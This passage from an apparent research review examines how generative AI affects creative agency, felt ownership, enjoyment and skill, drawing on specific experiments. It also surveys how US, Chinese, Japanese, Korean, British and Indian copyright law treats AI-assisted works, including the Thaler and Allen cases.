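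The conversations help explain the difference. Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations from each kind of AI help and found that 90 per cent of people in the model-led mode accepted the rewritten idea without developing it further. In the question mode, one participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the participant developed the idea into a system for detecting threats.

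In that example, the participant's new idea depended on a fact the AI supplied. The question mode combined facts, analogies and questions in a structured conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the questions.

A second experiment, with 640 people, gave different results. Participants had to invent a product for university students costing less than £40, and everyone using one of the structured modes began with an idea of at most 15 words. Maier and colleagues also added a model-led version that worked in several steps.

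This time suggestions produced much more varied ideas than either model-led version, by 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. Questions produced more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, by 0.39 standard deviations, but not significantly more than the version with several steps, and they produced less varied ideas than the ordinary chatbot. The quality results changed less, since questions and rewriting again improved quality and suggestions again did not.

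The diversity results changed so much in the second experiment that the paper is too generous in describing it as replicating all its key findings. Maier and colleagues suggest that people inventing a product had to identify a real need, so they could use suggestions as inspiration, whereas people repurposing car parts may simply have adopted the suggestions. This explanation is plausible and modestly favours the partner view. The form of the exchange made a large difference in both experiments, but the best form depended on the task.

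Another system, HAICo, combines suggestions with a separate stage for exploring. According to *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people examined more distinct ideas with HAICo than with ChatGPT, and nine said its ideas from other fields surprised them. Suggestions can therefore widen a search if people see them while still exploring and can easily compare them.

### Correcting the system before it generates

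To prevent fixation, Wang and Pushkarna's system, the Proactive Co-Creator, lets people correct the AI's assumptions before they see a finished picture. They argue that users anchor on a polished image and edit it, so each new version stays close to the first. Delaying the image is meant to let the user's own intentions set the starting point.

Suppose the poster designer asks for a dangerous-looking jazz trio, and the system's diagram shows that it has assumed they are in a basement. She can delete the basement or change it to a swimming pool before the system generates the image. She can also edit the details of each object and set the lighting, art style and camera angle. A separate control sets how much the system adds to the request. For a request about a cat's party, the lowest setting includes only what the user mentioned, the middle one might add a table, and the highest might add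 a disco ball.

When the user has finished, the system combines her changes into a revised instruction, which she can check before the system generates the image. This brings out choices she might otherwise have missed. A designer in the trial said the questions "highlighted my assumptions".

All eight participants said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. Four said the diagram gave them more agency and two said it gave them less, and one designer found that its structure didn't match how they were thinking. Another felt that describing a style only in words meant "yielding most creative styling choices to the model".

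The trial can show which controls people liked and where they got stuck, but not whether the system prevents anchoring. Wang and Pushkarna didn't compare it with a version that generated the image first, and they asked participants to remember how their usual tools felt. They also didn't measure how far people's final images departed from the AI's first assumptions. Five of the eight participants worked in AI research or engineering, so they may have been unusually comfortable editing a diagram of a prompt.

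The questions could also create anchors of their own. A designer who picks a suggested setting may never think of the swimming pool. The participant who felt steered by the multiple-choice options made this kind of complaint. An open question would avoid the problem but take more effort, as Maier and colleagues' question mode did.

Some evidence from music supports intermediate steps. In *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (2026), people using an AI music system moved from a theme to the qualities it suggested and then to musical settings. A composer might begin with "homesickness", decide that it feels slow and distant, and then choose a tempo. Given the same complex theme as the comparison group, people who used these steps produced more varied interpretations. The steps let them make decisions that a one-line request would have left to the AI.

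### Is a good plan enough?

In some ways the evidence is encouraging for people who want to plan a work and delegate the rest. In Li, Hu and colleagues' experiment, the human plans clearly shaped the finished stories, even after five stages of AI work. A planner could point to parts of the plot that were there because of her.

However, those plans were long relative to the resulting stories. Planners had to write at least 60 words, and the AI agents kept their stories to roughly 100 to 300 words. At that ratio, a plan for a 10,000-word story would need at least 2,000 words. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who types one sentence and receives a novel, or who asks for a poster and approves a four-line list of steps.

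The planners also never saw the stories written from their plans, so they couldn't discover halfway through that a minor character was more interesting than the hero and change the ending. Cao's account of creative control requires that a person's reasons can develop during the work and affect what happens next. On that account, the planners had real influence over the stories but very limited agency, however good their plans were. Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that real writers move back and forth between planning and writing, and that many may work out the story sentence by sentence.

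A planner with an interactive tool could do better because she could look at a draft, revise the plan and ask for another version. Adobe's agent and the Proactive Co-Creator both allow this in some form. But this would help only if her revisions changed the work. In the writing experiment, the human reviewers could see a problem and describe it, but the AI revisers they relied on mostly didn't act on their comments. A designer is in much the same position if she repeatedly moves the trio out of the basement and the tool still produces a basement scene.

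Even in a responsive system, the AI would do the wording or brushwork, and how much that matters depends on the work. If a club needs a clear notice with the right date, the designer may lose nothing she cares about by delegating the lettering. The sentences matter much more in a short story, as Chiang argued, and Dong and Yakura's AI explanations converged, which suggests that many other writers would get similar sentences.

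Planning is also narrower than framing, which includes choosing the task and defining success. The participants in these experiments planned stories, metaphors and products, but the researchers had already framed the work. A working designer may decide that the club needs a better name more than it needs a poster, and a tool that starts with the poster's appearance gives her no reason to consider that.

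## How AI help affects felt ownership, enjoyment and skill

People who use AI for part of a creative work may feel that the result isn't really theirs, enjoy making it less, or do worse when they next work alone. These effects can occur separately. For example, a designer might enjoy making posters with an image generator and feel that they are hers while her drawing slowly gets worse.

### Measuring psychological ownership

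Psychologists think people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it and by putting time, energy and something of themselves into it. Researchers usually measure this feeling just by asking about it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked people who had produced postcards with AI:

- "To whom should this text belong?" (ownership)
- "Who was in control over the content of the postcard?" (control)
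- "Who took the lead in writing?" (leadership)

People answered by marking a line from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). The ownership question is a bit awkward because it uses the word "should", so answers can reflect a judgment about who ought to own the text as well as a feeling of ownership. Someone who thinks customers own whatever they order could answer "me" without feeling any attachment to the text.

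Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked writers to rate their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7, and averaged the ratings. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, was 0.96, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.86 between any two ratings. The average is therefore reliable, but it can hardly distinguish a writer who feels responsible for a story from one who feels emotionally connected to it.

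### The AI ghostwriter effect

In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards as if they were visiting New York and to upload them to a blog-style website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of a second, which GPT-3 had drafted, chose a third from three AI drafts, and simply received the fourth. The upload form had an empty field for the author.

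People tended to say the AI's texts should belong to the AI. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field, and most of the others gave their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant called AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Two days later, 13 of the 30 said disclosing AI help should be mandatory, so at least six of them supported a rule they hadn't followed.

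The form may explain a lot of this. In December 2022, another 96 people picked the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 credited the AI. The two experiments differed in other ways, but many people in the first may not have thought to enter software in an author field. A name on a postcard also mainly shows who sent it, so it is a weaker claim to authorship than a name on a novel.

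The 96 participants each received two postcards written by GPT-3, but were told that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. Seventy-nine participants credited the human and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a McNemar's test statistic of 31.92, but that figure doesn't fit the counts. The test divides the square of the gap by the number of people who credited one ghostwriter but not the other. With a gap of eight, there must be at least eight such people, so the statistic can't exceed 64 ÷ 8 = 8. People may well credit software less readily than a human ghostwriter, but this result is weak evidence for it.

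### Do longer prompts restore ownership?

Joshi and Vogel had 31 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words, each built around three given nouns. Everyone wrote one story alone and produced three by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo, with limits on the length of each prompt.

| How the person made the story | Felt ownership, 1–7 | Similarity of prompt to story, 0–1 | Mental demand, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 | 1.61 |
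| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 | 2.68 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| Wrote it alone | 6.29 | – | 4.10 |

Longer prompts increased felt ownership, but with diminishing returns. Going from 3 words to an average of 67 raised ownership by 2.1 points, while another 93 words added only 0.7. In a second experiment, 34 people wrote prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words. Ownership levelled off at about 4.6 regardless of the minimum, compared with 6.19 for stories they wrote alone. Long prompts therefore restored about 60 per cent of the ownership that people lost with a three-word prompt.

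In the first experiment, people took an average of 8.4 minutes to write the longest prompts, compared with 9.5 minutes to write the whole story themselves. Of the 62 prompts with at least 50 words, 25 consisted entirely of plot and read like unfinished stories, while only four contained nothing but instructions. This may help explain the plateau, because people who had already told the story in their own words then received a version in someone else's. The effort of writing such long prompts also limits the practical value of the finding, since few people would use a generator for a novel if they had to write a novel-length prompt first.

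### Effort or influence?

Longer prompts could increase a writer's sense of ownership because they give her more say in the story or because they take more work. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025), helps separate these explanations. Its 29 participants could write prompts of any length for GPT-4.5, but short ones were tedious to submit. One design made people hold down the submit button for up to a minute, and another made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Each word they typed reduced the chore, and 150 words removed it. Someone who typed 15 words had to move the slider 203 times.

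On a scale of 0 to 100, median ownership rose from 28 with an ordinary button to 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider. Median prompt length rose from 15 words to 35 and 49 respectively. Ownership correlated only weakly with prompt length and with the story's resemblance to the prompt (0.28 for both), and more strongly with mental demand (0.50) and effort (0.42). Moving a slider contributes nothing to a story, but one participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story after using the slider "since I sort of had to work for it".

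Another 30 people used the same designs while an AI suggested ways to expand their prompts, such as asking how the characters' relationship influences the story. With the held button and the slider, the median prompt grew to more than 150 words. Ownership was not significantly higher than without suggestions, but the median for the held button was 59, compared with 41 before, so a real gain may have gone undetected in groups this small. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so part of the rise in both experiments could come from people getting used to the task. The same two researchers ran all of these experiments, so an independent replication would be useful.

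Some people knowingly give up ownership for other benefits. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Zhuoyan Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when AI was the main writer, but accepted lower pay to get AI help. They also cite Gero and Chilton's study of a program that suggests metaphors to poets. The poets felt less ownership, especially when the suggestions were good.

### From feeling in control to being in control

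People's feelings of control and ownership reflect their actual control to some extent. In Draxler and colleagues' first experiment, people felt most in control when they wrote the postcard, less when they edited one, and least when they chose or received one. They felt no more in control when they chose from three drafts than when they received only one, which seems about right for such a small choice. Felt ownership matched actual control less closely. It didn't differ significantly between editing, choosing and receiving, even though people could rewrite part of the text when editing.

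The experiment with Sasha shows that people's sense of ownership can change even when their control doesn't. Participants had no influence over the wording of either postcard, but they claimed slightly more ownership when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had (d = 0.21). The supposed ghostwriter was the only difference. The heavy copiers in Jo and Raghavan's trials, many of whom said they had stayed in control, may be a more worrying case, as may the designer who chooses freely among twelve smoky basements but never decided on a basement.

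People can also underestimate their own contribution. A designer might reject forty versions of a poster until the lifeguard's chair looks menacing enough, then feel that the picture belongs to the machine because she didn't draw any of it. On Cao's account she created it, since her reasons shaped each round. The people who wrote 150-word prompts may have underestimated their contribution too. They had often supplied most of the plot, yet their ownership scores were far lower than for stories they wrote alone. A low score can therefore mean either that a person did little or that she did a lot but doesn't think it counts.

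Feelings of ownership are even weaker evidence of creative control when a company designs its product to produce them. The company could add a slider, find that ownership scores rise, and claim that its users have more creative control. To support that claim, it would have to show that users' decisions now affect the work more.

### Enjoyment

Some of these feelings matter whether or not they reveal who was in control. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) gave 225 students at UK universities ten minutes to write about 100 words on uses for a printer that could print anything in the year 2097. They randomly assigned students to work with or without ChatGPT. A language model counted the uses each student proposed and the different kinds of use among them. For example, houses, villages and buildings counted as three uses of one kind.

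Overall, students with ChatGPT proposed more uses and more kinds of use, made fewer errors and finished sooner. Non-native English speakers benefited most. Native speakers who had used ChatGPT before got faster but not significantly better. About 27 per cent of the ChatGPT group let it do the whole task, and they scored higher than those who worked back and forth with it. That result fits a task that rewards long lists, which language models write easily, but it is little evidence about writing a good story.

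Before and after the task, students rated the value, enjoyment, difficulty and effort of creative writing from 1 to 5. Those who used ChatGPT found it easier but, overall, enjoyed and valued it less afterwards. Ratings barely changed among those who worked alone. In the story-chain experiment, too, people who reviewed drafts enjoyed their part less than people who wrote them.

Mei and colleagues' conclusion that using ChatGPT undermines the value and enjoyment of creativity is too broad. Native speakers with previous ChatGPT experience showed no significant change in any of the four ratings, and some of the declines in other groups weren't significant either. The ChatGPT users were also required to use the tool, which may have reduced their enjoyment.

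These changes may be brief. After ten minutes, moral acceptance of AI in creative writing had risen by 0.63 points among students who had to use it and fallen by 0.73 among those who weren't allowed to. If moral views can shift that much so quickly, the drop in enjoyment over the same period may not last either. But a lasting drop could eventually affect skill, because people tend to practise less when they don't enjoy the work.

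### Working alone after using AI

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) tested how people performed without AI a few minutes after using it. In one experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe, with two minutes for each object. For the first three objects, one group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven GPT-4o strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a fourth object alone.

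The people who had seen strategies were significantly less original on the fourth object than those who had always worked alone, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. The people who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had always worked alone.

In the other experiment, 640 people looked for a word that goes with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". GPT-4o gave some people the answers to three problems and others lists of associated words as hints. On two later problems without help, the people who had received hints were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had never had AI help (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received answers were not significantly less accurate.

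This result may surprise many people, who would expect a coach to teach more than an answer sheet does. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the hints gave people too much to take in, and that reading them may have been tiring. The AI "coach" also only displayed a list and couldn't respond to anyone's ideas. The results are therefore weak evidence against a system that discusses the user's own idea, as Maier and colleagues' question mode did.

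### A temporary dip or a lost skill?

Each of Kumar and colleagues' experiments lasted about ten minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to lose a skill. Participants may still have been thinking about the strategies and hints when the help stopped. The comparison group had also just practised the task three times without help. Kumar and colleagues didn't test anyone's unaided performance on these tasks at the start, so they can't tell whether AI users got worse or improved less.

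Over longer periods, it matters whether people who use AI lose skill or only gain less of it. Suppose two illustrators both score 50 out of 100 on a drawing test. After three months, the one who draws by hand scores 60 and the one who uses a generator scores 55. The second has fallen behind but hasn't lost any skill. If she had dropped to 45, she would have lost some, though if a week of drawing brought her back to 50, she was probably just rusty. A single test after the three months couldn't distinguish these cases, because it would show only that she was behind.

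By contrast, Baines, Patrao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of ChatGPT on student performance*, report that students who used ChatGPT for one essay scored higher on a second essay that they wrote without it. Perhaps they learned from the help, as people can learn from a good example. But these were academic essays, and a second essay can't show what a year of regular use would do. Meng and colleagues followed painters for five years, but their interviews recorded how the painters worked and felt, not how well they could draw unaided.

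The effect on creative agency also depends on which skill a person loses. A designer who forgets how to cut a person out of a photograph by hand may never miss that skill. But if she can no longer tell that a layout is dull, she can't direct the generator well, so she has less creative agency. Kumar and colleagues' tasks involved listing ideas and finding words, so their results don't show whether AI weakens people's ability to judge and revise a work.

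### Who benefits at work

Companies often buy AI tools hoping to make their employees more creative. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which only 26 per cent of employees who used such tools said their creativity had improved. Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with 250 staff of a Chinese technology consultancy, giving a random selection of them access to ChatGPT. The experiment took place during a regular workweek, according to Freeman News, from Tulane University's business school.

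Supervisors and outside evaluators rated the employees with ChatGPT as more creative. The benefit was greatest for people with strong metacognitive strategies, such as thinking through the steps of a task, tracking whether an approach is working and changing it if it isn't. A summary from MIT Sloan, the business school where researcher Jackson Lu works, makes the stronger claim that only these employees benefited. Lu said employees need to direct the tool rather than follow it.

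Sun and colleagues think ChatGPT helped by giving people information and more freedom to organise their work. For instance, a consultant who notices she is stuck on a problem can have ChatGPT summarise a report while she takes a break or does something simpler, then return to the problem with a fresh mind. If she didn't notice, she would just keep going. Some of the creative benefit may therefore come from what people do away from the tool.

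The researchers randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but not the habits of planning and monitoring one's work. People with these habits may also be more experienced or conscientious, so teaching the habits to everyone might not produce the same gains. The ratings also don't show who made the decisions, or how well the employees would have done afterwards without ChatGPT. Still, the result fits Mikeda's emphasis on metacognition. If she is also right that routine use leaves some of these habits unpractised, heavy users could gradually lose the habits that make the tool useful to them.

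In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, by contrast, the least creative writers gained most. The results may differ because those writers got a story idea at the press of a button, while the consultants had to work out what to ask for and what to do with the reply. If so, tools that supply ready-made ideas may narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers, while giving everyone an open-ended chatbot may mostly help employees who already plan their work well.

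## Who the law treats as the author

Researchers can leave open how much of a generated poster its user created, but a copyright examiner has to decide which of the user's contributions count as authorship. American examiners handle about half a million applications a year and have registered thousands of works made using AI, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing.

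The rules that determine authorship are mostly much older than generative AI. Copyright protects expression, such as a particular drawing or run of sentences, but not ideas. The expression must also be original, which takes only a little creativity. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

American courts have also dealt with many people who gave instructions while somebody else did the work. In one case, a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court treated these as ideas, which don't make anyone an author. In another, a man directed a printing firm so closely in combining several maps that the firm only had to transcribe what he wanted, so the court named him as the author. These cases match the earlier comparison between a customer who commissions an illustrator and an architect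 whose builders have little left to decide.

### Why prompts are not enough in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these rules to generated works. It concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to be its authors, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system largely determines how to express them.

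For example, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of instructions about lighting and style. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. Gemini also supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper.

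The cat is a rather easy example, because the prompt didn't specify its breed or pose. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had told the Office that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. The Office replied that even a very detailed prompt doesn't control how the system carries it out. The experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports the Office's reply better than the cat does, since people mostly failed to reproduce a picture that the model was known to be able to make.

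The Office also points out that the same prompt can produce many different pictures. That argument is weaker, because Midjourney, a popular image generator, lets users fix the "seed", a number that starts the process, and then returns nearly the same image each time. A user who fixes the seed still hasn't chosen the cat's breed. The Office says elsewhere in its report that the degree of human control matters, not whether the result is predictable.

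In the Office's view, even revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make someone an author, because each attempt only rolls the dice again. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared it to spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. That comparison overstates the role of chance, since a gambler can't influence the wheel, while a designer who adds "swimming pool" to her prompt will usually get one. But it is partly right, because much of people's apparent steering in Vafa and colleagues' study may have been luck.

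Some people told the Copyright Office that a user becomes the author of AI output by accepting it, even if she didn't plan it. A 1951 appeals court opinion gives this view some support. It suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accident as his own work. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, replied that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't painted it. The Office agreed with Gervais. The engraver is also a poor comparison for an AI user, because he had made the rest of the engraving himself.

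Adobe took the same side in its 2023 comments, telling the Office that a prompt returns an output "based solely on the AI's interpretation". It now tells customers that they remain in the director's chair. These positions are hard to reconcile when a customer types one sentence and lets the agent run, but less so when the customer edits the result.

### What a person can claim

A person can still claim authorship of what she contributed. The Office recognises human material that remains visible in the output, creative selection and arrangement of generated material, and creative changes to it. Four applications show which claims it has accepted and which it has refused.

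| Work | What the person contributed | What the Office registered |
|---|---|---|
| *Rose Enigma*, an image | A hand drawing of a mask with roses, plus a prompt | The parts of the drawing still visible in the output |
| *Suryast*, an image | A photograph, plus an instruction to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | Nothing |
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | Text, and the choice and layout of generated pictures | The text and the arrangement, but not the pictures |
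| *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image | The choice and arrangement of regenerated parts | The selection, coordination and arrangement |

In *Rose Enigma*, the Office could still see the artist's outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the shape and placement of four leaves. The registration excluded what the generator had added, including the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows. In *Suryast*, the original photograph was not visible enough in the final image, and the Office thought the applicant had too little control over how the software changed it. An artist who uploads a sketch therefore has a better claim if the generator follows it closely than if it changes the sketch in unexpected ways.

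*A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows how selecting and editing AI output can be enough for legal authorship. Invoke, a company that sells an AI image platform, made the picture to test the rules. The company started with a generated image and used inpainting, in which the user marks part of an image and the generator redraws only that part. Invoke chose where to inpaint, picked among the results and combined them. It claimed rights in those choices but not in the individual pieces the AI drew.

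The Office refused the application in August 2024 and granted it on 30 January 2025. According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), the changes took only ten minutes and made little visible difference. The registration is correspondingly narrow. Someone who copied the whole picture could be copying Invoke's arrangement, but someone who copied a single generated patch would probably take nothing that Invoke owns.

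This result is more defensible than the ten minutes of work might suggest, because the law has never set a minimum time, and a photographer may need only a second to take a picture. The Office explains that editing one region at a time can let a user control where individual elements go, which a prompt alone does not. It decides case by case whether the edits are creative enough, and generally considers a selection of only two or three elements insufficient.

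### Thaler v. Perlmutter: no human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the opposite extreme in 2019, when he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he named the machine as the only author and himself as just the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter.

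He lost in the district court in 2023 and again in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2025. The appeals court held that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". According to the Office's filing, the judges pointed out that US copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, rules that make no sense for a machine.

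The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case and left the appeals court's ruling in place, but the justices gave no reasons, so their refusal isn't a ruling of their own. The case also offers little guidance for ordinary users of generators. Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously, so the courts never had to decide how much human direction would be enough for authorship.

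### Allen v. Perlmutter: at least 624 prompts

Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each attempt produced four images, about 2,500 in all. He picked one, asked for variations and chose among those, then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

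An examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" after Midjourney generated the picture, and offered to consider a registration limited to what he had added. Allen wanted to register the whole image, so he declined to disclaim the generated part. The Office refused the application and then rejected two requests to reconsider. Allen sued in September 2024.

Allen argues that the Copyright Office applied the wrong legal standard, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). He has also compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court accepted a photographer as an author in 1884, but it relied on what he had done in front of the camera, such as posing his subject, arranging the costume and draperies, and evoking the expression he wanted. The Office says that Allen made no comparable decisions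 about the details of his image. It attributes those details mostly to Midjourney's training data and the random noise from which each picture starts.

Allen's case would be stronger if he could show how closely the final image followed his instructions. However, he refused to give the Office his prompts and described them only in general terms, covering details such as the scene, tone, colours and composition. The court reviews the same record the Office had, so it may decide the leading American case on prompting without seeing the prompts.

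Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the Office filed its request on 16 January 2026. The case was undecided in July, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Even a ruling for the Office might be narrow. The court interprets the Copyright Act for itself but defers heavily to the Office's findings of fact. It could uphold the refusal because Allen wouldn't disclaim material he didn't author. That would leave open whether more detailed prompts, or a generator that follows prompts more closely, could make someone the author of the whole picture.

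### China and Japan give prompting more weight

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided Li v. Liu, a dispute over an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion. Like the American courts, it assumed that an author must be human, but it found that the person who used the generator was the author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court relied on his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments, which it saw as an intellectual achievement reflecting his personal expression.

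The two countries therefore disagree mainly about how to treat prompts. The Beijing court treated choosing and adjusting them as part of making the picture, whereas the US Office treats it as telling somebody else what to make. The number of prompts doesn't settle which view is right, since 150 careful changes could determine more of an image than 624 casual ones. Li v. Liu also isn't binding on other Chinese courts, so it doesn't guarantee protection to others who write as many prompts.

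Japan's 2024 guidelines list four factors: the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the user's selection among the results, and any later human changes. If a designer rejects forty versions of a poster, the second and third factors count somewhat in her favor. In the United States, neither would help her unless she also changed the picture herself. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position and limits protection to the part of an output that a person has altered, or a creative arrangement of several outputs.

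### Britain's rule for works without a human author

The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works when "there is no human author of the work". It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made.

If a designer types one line and gets a poster, she may well be the person who made the arrangements. But the employer who set up the system or the company that built it might also claim to be that person. By 2022, no court had applied the rule to AI. Thaler might have done better under this law than in America, because he could have claimed the picture as the person who made the arrangements for it, instead of insisting that the machine was its author.

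The government reviewed the rule in 2021 and 2022 and kept it, having found no clear evidence that removing it would help or harm innovation. In December 2024 it opened another consultation, which again covered computer-generated works. The rule was still in force when the U.S. Copyright Office surveyed foreign laws the following month.

India has a similar provision, which names the person who "causes the work to be created" as the author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that this doesn't make the software an author. The Indian Copyright Office rejected an application that named an AI system, DABUS, as the author, after the system's American creator refused to change the name.

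Rules of this kind assign ownership of a generated work without treating the owner as its creator, though "author" is an odd word for someone who only made the arrangements. They also give an exclusive right to people who may have made almost no choices about the work, which could encourage companies to generate images in bulk.

### Does the legal test track creative agency?

The American test for authorship partly tracks creative agency. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a human author must have "determined sufficient expressive elements". The designer who used a drawing program easily meets this test, but the one who typed a single line does not, much as Chiang's argument about choices would suggest.

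But framing doesn't count toward authorship under this test. Deciding that the trio should look dangerous, or that they belong in an empty swimming pool, is legally an idea, however much the poster depends on it. There is good reason not to let the designer own that idea, because she could then stop every other designer from putting a jazz trio in a pool. The same rule applies whether someone uses AI or commissions a human artist.

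The law's results can look strange when compared with the experiments on dividing up the work. In Li, Hu and colleagues' story chains, a person's plan shaped the finished story through five stages of AI writing, yet the planner could probably claim copyright only in those of her own words that survived. Doshi and Hauser's writers would count as authors even where GPT-4 supplied the idea, since the Copyright Office says that using AI to brainstorm shouldn't affect the copyright in what a person then writes.

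Only some forms of judgement count as authorship. Arranging several images can, but picking one does not. If Bennett Miller's exhibited pictures came from prompts alone, the Office would presumably refuse to register any one of them, however carefully he selected it, though he might be able to register a book of them. Anyone who thinks Miller's judgement gave those pictures their character will find this unsatisfying.

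How someone makes a change can also matter more than why. If the poster designer removes the musicians' scowls and moves the lifeguard's chair herself in an editor, she may have authored those changes, but if she gets the same picture by rewriting the prompt, she has authored none of it. On Cao's account, she exercised creative agency both times because her reasons determined what changed. The legal distinction can be defended on practical grounds, since an examiner can compare two versions of an image but can't check what the designer was thinking.

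Legal authorship is also a poor measure of how much agency somebody had. The law requires so little creativity that a few minutes of editing can qualify a work for registration, while months of prompting may not. The legal author need not have made any of the decisions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) points out that Invoke is the author of *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, because US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make for it. A designer at an agency could frame the poster, draw the chair by hand and reject forty versions, and the agency would still be the legal author. Whether her name appears on the poster would depend on her contract.
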